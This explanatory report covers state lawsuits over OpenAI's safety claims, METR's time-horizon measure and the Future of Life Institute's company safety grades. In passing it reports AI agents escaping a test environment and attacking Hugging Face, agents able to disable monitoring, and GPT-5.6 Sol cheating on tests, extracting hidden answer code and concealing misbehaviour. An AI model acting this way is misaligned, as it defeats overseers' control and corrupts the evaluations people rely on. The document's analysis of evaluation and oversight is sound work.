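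American states have begun to challenge AI companies over what those companies told ordinary users. On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They also allege that the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to kill themselves or others. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, the states further allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks.

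OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. All the incidents in the complaints may date from before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted that nobody had proved the allegations in court.

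The suits rely largely on consumer protection laws, under which courts generally judge a statement by the impression it leaves on its audience. The US Federal Trade Commission set out the usual approach in a 1983 policy statement, and many state courts follow similar principles. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their decisions. A literally true statement can therefore be deceptive, and accurate small print may not make up for a misleading headline. If a company addresses a particular group, such as teenagers, the test is how a reasonable member of that group would understand the statement.

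Under this approach, the same figure could be acceptable in one format and deceptive in another. Suppose a developer reports that it has halved the success rate of one kind of attack. Many customers would take this as a claim about total risk if they saw it in an advertisement headed "Twice as safe", but few specialists would if they read it in a system card alongside the method and the other results. None of the allegations described here is based on a figure in a system card, so these cases may not settle how courts would treat one.

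Florida, which had filed its own suit in June 2026, sued over a much vaguer statement. According to News From The States, its complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, which includes the words "Built with safety in mind," and the state responds, "Not so." Companies can often defend vague praise of their own products as opinion that no reasonable person would rely on, while a specific claim is easier to prove true or false. This could encourage developers to describe safety in general terms and leave out the numbers. But a court could still decide that several vague assurances together gave parents a false impression.

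California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, bears more directly on system cards because it concerns what OpenAI said about its testing. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. Readers of safety results depend on such assurances because they can't inspect the tests themselves.

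In the eight October suits, the states challenge what OpenAI said and also accuse it of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the health or safety of the community. They could in principle win on the nuisance claim even if every statement by the company was accurate. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, is therefore too narrow in describing the theory behind the suits as about what OpenAI said and not whether the model is dangerous. California also makes both kinds of claim. IBTimes UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* that the state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, and that no court has yet ruled on the case.

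The California case also bears on Manheim's worry about candour, because part of the evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's announcement that some internal agents could disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI pointed to its published reports as evidence of transparency and objected that the state had singled it out for a problem every major developer has identified. Developers will have a reason to promise less if California wins mainly because of OpenAI's earlier assurances, and they may decide to publish less about their failures if the state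 wins mainly because of the company's later disclosures.

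## Headline capability figures and safety grades for AI companies

Few people read system cards directly, but one chart by an outside evaluator, the Berkeley nonprofit METR, has reached researchers, investors and chief executives. It shows each AI model's estimated time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. The chart measures capability, but people cite it as evidence of both danger and progress. Safety grades for AI companies condense information further, to a letter. The evidence on both measures is specific to AI, but it consists of documented cases and reanalyses of data. No published experiment appears to have tested how either measure changes the beliefs of the public, officials or investors.

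### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on expert estimates. Each model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt passes or fails.

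METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

Task length is the time a person needs. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's record. When the task length equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Two invented models with the same h show why β matters:

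| Length of task for a person | Model A (h = 8 hours, β = 1) | Model B (h = 8 hours, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

Both models would appear on the chart at 8 hours. A customer who needs an 80% success rate could give model A tasks of up to 2 hours, but model B only tasks of up to 30 minutes.

A model may always succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail at others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembles the tasks that GPT-5 always fails would get little use from it, whatever its horizon.

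The curve can even make a better model look worse. In an analysis of its own method, METR altered the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the model's occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve could fall more steeply. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

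### What the hours mean

In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors published a note with METR about how people misread the results. He still believed in the core findings but thought many readers overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

The hours in a time horizon are a person's working hours, not the time an AI can work alone. AI models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. An employer cannot hand over every job shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. METR would need far more tasks to measure a horizon at 99%. The people who set the times were new to each task, so METR compares a 2-hour task to 2 hours' work by a freelancer or new hire, not by an employee who knows the project.

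Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work, so the software figure does not measure general ability. When METR applied the method to tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at its screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. In the January note, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about 2 minutes.

Even for software, the figures are rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The January note's author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wider still, at 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean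 it." Readers could see the Opus 4.6 interval by hovering over the model's dot on the chart.

The main reason is a shortage of hard tasks. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the model's horizon dropped from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of tasks at which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR thought the drop probably just showed how much a few tasks can affect the result. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

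### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

A month later, one model's result depended almost entirely on a scoring rule. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

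| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

None of the three scoring rules is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieved without cheating, but may underestimate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes gives the model the same credit for finding the answer key as for doing the work.

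METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR's judgement therefore depended mostly on information outside the headline figure.

The press handled this case well. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the problem in its headline and explained that the horizon did not measure continuous running time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also led with the cheating, and both gave the range from 11.3 to over 270 hours. Cheating was more newsworthy than another time-horizon estimate, and METR may also have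 helped by putting all three figures in its summary and endorsing none of them, which left journalists no single number to report.

The cheating may matter more for safety than the time horizon, though it is hard to interpret. The model sometimes tried to conceal its misbehaviour, according to METR's observations and incidents that OpenAI shared. METR was partly reassured that such obvious misbehaviour had come to light, because it thought more worrying tendencies probably would too. It warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate in the next model would therefore be reassuring only if METR could rule this out.

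### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

The software around a model can change a headline figure as much as a scoring rule can. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained the lower score with a standard set-up it uses to compare developers. The higher score came from a set-up with features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps at hand as it works.

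Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's features, so OpenAI's claim that it "saturates" the test fits only the higher score. That score is useful to a customer who will run the model with those features, but it can't be compared with a rival's score from the standard set-up. Neither score shows whether the model is safe, and someone who saw them in separate articles could mistake the difference for rapid progress.

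### How people repeated the time horizon

Some reports repeated METR's number but changed its meaning. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR's figure described the length of the tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate. According to METR's January note, doubling this time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate. Even if a model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

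Equal steps on the chart may not be equally difficult for AI models either, so doubling the time horizon may not always represent the same improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

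Other reports lost the margin of error or the date. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* says that in April 2026 an AI could do "17 hours of human work". That figure was above METR's limit for reliable measurement. The article mentions the 50% success rate and says that METR could no longer measure accurately, but it gives no confidence interval. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original paper gave about seven months and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

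The largest misreadings concern the future. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who treat the chart as proof that AI will soon have most of a skilled person's abilities, and worriers who treat it as proof of coming catastrophe. The article notes that the chart measures neither the number of jobs AI could replace nor the likelihood of an AI takeover. MIT Technology Review had called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, a METR employee quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph".

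This documents what people wrote and claimed, but it doesn't measure how much the figure changed their minds. The same column in The Indian Express reports that AI companies competed to beat each other's horizons, and suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. It doesn't estimate this effect, which would be hard to do because investors who saw the chart also saw the models improve, and a chief executive who changed strategy after reading about it may have been impressed by the products.

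An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers could describe GPT-5.6 Sol to all participants in the same words, then show one group only the 11.3-hour estimate, another only the 270-hour estimate and a third all three estimates. If the groups gave different forecasts for jobs or catastrophic risk, the headline figure would have caused the difference. Explaining the cheating to half of each group would show whether context corrects the effect.

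### What the trend can and cannot show

The chart became popular partly because it made AI models easier to compare over time. Models soon master most tests, and researchers replace them with harder ones whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* credits METR with putting very different tests on a common scale, based on how long the tasks take a person. This made it possible to compare GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with models that write complex programs. The article also complains that many people misread the study as confirming that AI would replace most workers within five years.

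Errors that ruin a comparison between two models do much less damage to a long trend. Suppose a model has a 1-hour horizon and horizons double every seven months. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes about 7.4 doublings, or 52 months. If the model's true horizon is 30 minutes or 2 hours, the date moves only seven months later or earlier. The January note likewise defends the rate of growth over several years, and says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

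Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart shows almost nothing of substance, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a very small, biased sample of people. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would stay the same, because the error would affect old and new models equally.

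An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it would change the trend's slope. METR has few measured human completion times for its longest tasks and often relies on estimates. According to METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and those for the longest tasks are probably too high. METR acknowledges in the January note that a systematic error in these estimates could lead it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Witkin's criticism is therefore stronger against claims of recent acceleration than against the slower long-term trend.

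Whether test tasks are contrived matters most when people extrapolate from them to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could do at 80% reliability rose much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam doesn't blame METR, which had warned that its tasks were much "cleaner" than real work. His data don't show whether the chart correctly describes progress on METR's own tasks.

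METR has since tried to cover more of that messier work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Seen beside the rising curve, these results give readers good reason not to apply the curve to every kind of intellectual work.

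### A report card for companies

A time horizon at least has a unit that readers recognise, even if they misinterpret it. A company's safety grade combines judgements with no natural unit at all. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades across 37 indicators in six areas:

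| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

Existential safety covers dangers to humanity as a whole, such as losing control of AI systems that are as capable as people. Anthropic came first overall with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. On the institute's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- 2.7, so Anthropic's C+ was 0.04 points short of a B-.

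The overall grade hides how bad the existential safety results were. A company with the best grade in every area would average 2.55, a C+, if all six areas counted equally. Without existential safety, the average would be 2.8, a B-. If existential safety counted for half of the total, it would be 2.05, a C. For a reader who thinks that losing control of AI is by far the greatest danger, the best existential safety grade, a D+, is more useful than the overall grade. It is easy to find because the index's two-page summary shows the grades for each area together.

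### What a low grade can mean

The reviewers relied mostly on public documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine completed. The three companies with an overall F, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were among the four that did not respond. A company that takes precautions but doesn't describe them can therefore do badly. This is partly intentional, since information sharing is one of the areas graded, but missing information can lower the other grades too, so an outsider can't tell how much of an F reflects dangerous practices rather than a lack of evidence.

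Mistral, which came last, also objected that the index does not suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. A developer can't monitor or switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so it will show fewer safeguards under a framework designed around a company's continuing control of its models. The objection is reasonable if the ranking is read as a measure of the company's effort, but weaker if it is read as a measure of risk, because a missing safeguard offers no protection even when the developer had no way to apply it.

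Even the top grade gives less information about harm than some readers assume. In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) describes Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, then contrasts this with a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used. The index's reviewers had criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", but a C+ cannot convey that criticism. They had also found only that Anthropic's practices were the best among nine companies, which is a much weaker claim than that its systems cause the least harm.

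### Why rankings disagree

The companies' ranking can change with the area graded. Meta came fourth overall but got a D- for current harms, while two companies ranked below it got a C-. Meta did better on risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, which raised its average. A parent or business customer worried about harm from today's products could reasonably prefer the ranking for current harms.

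Results from tests of model behaviour can differ even more sharply from the index's grades. In late June METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate it had detected in a public model, and in early July OpenAI came second of nine in the index. These results can both be right, because METR measured a model's behaviour in its tests, while the index's reviewers graded the company's conduct, including how much it disclosed. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw reasoning and told it about internal incidents. That openness helped expose the model's faults, and a grade for information sharing should reward it.

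Either kind of assessment can also go out of date. In Gray Swan's later comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate. Gray Swan's test differed from METR's, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI had fixed the problem METR found. But a customer choosing an agent in late 2026 would have learned more about cheating from the newer test than from OpenAI's place in the July index.
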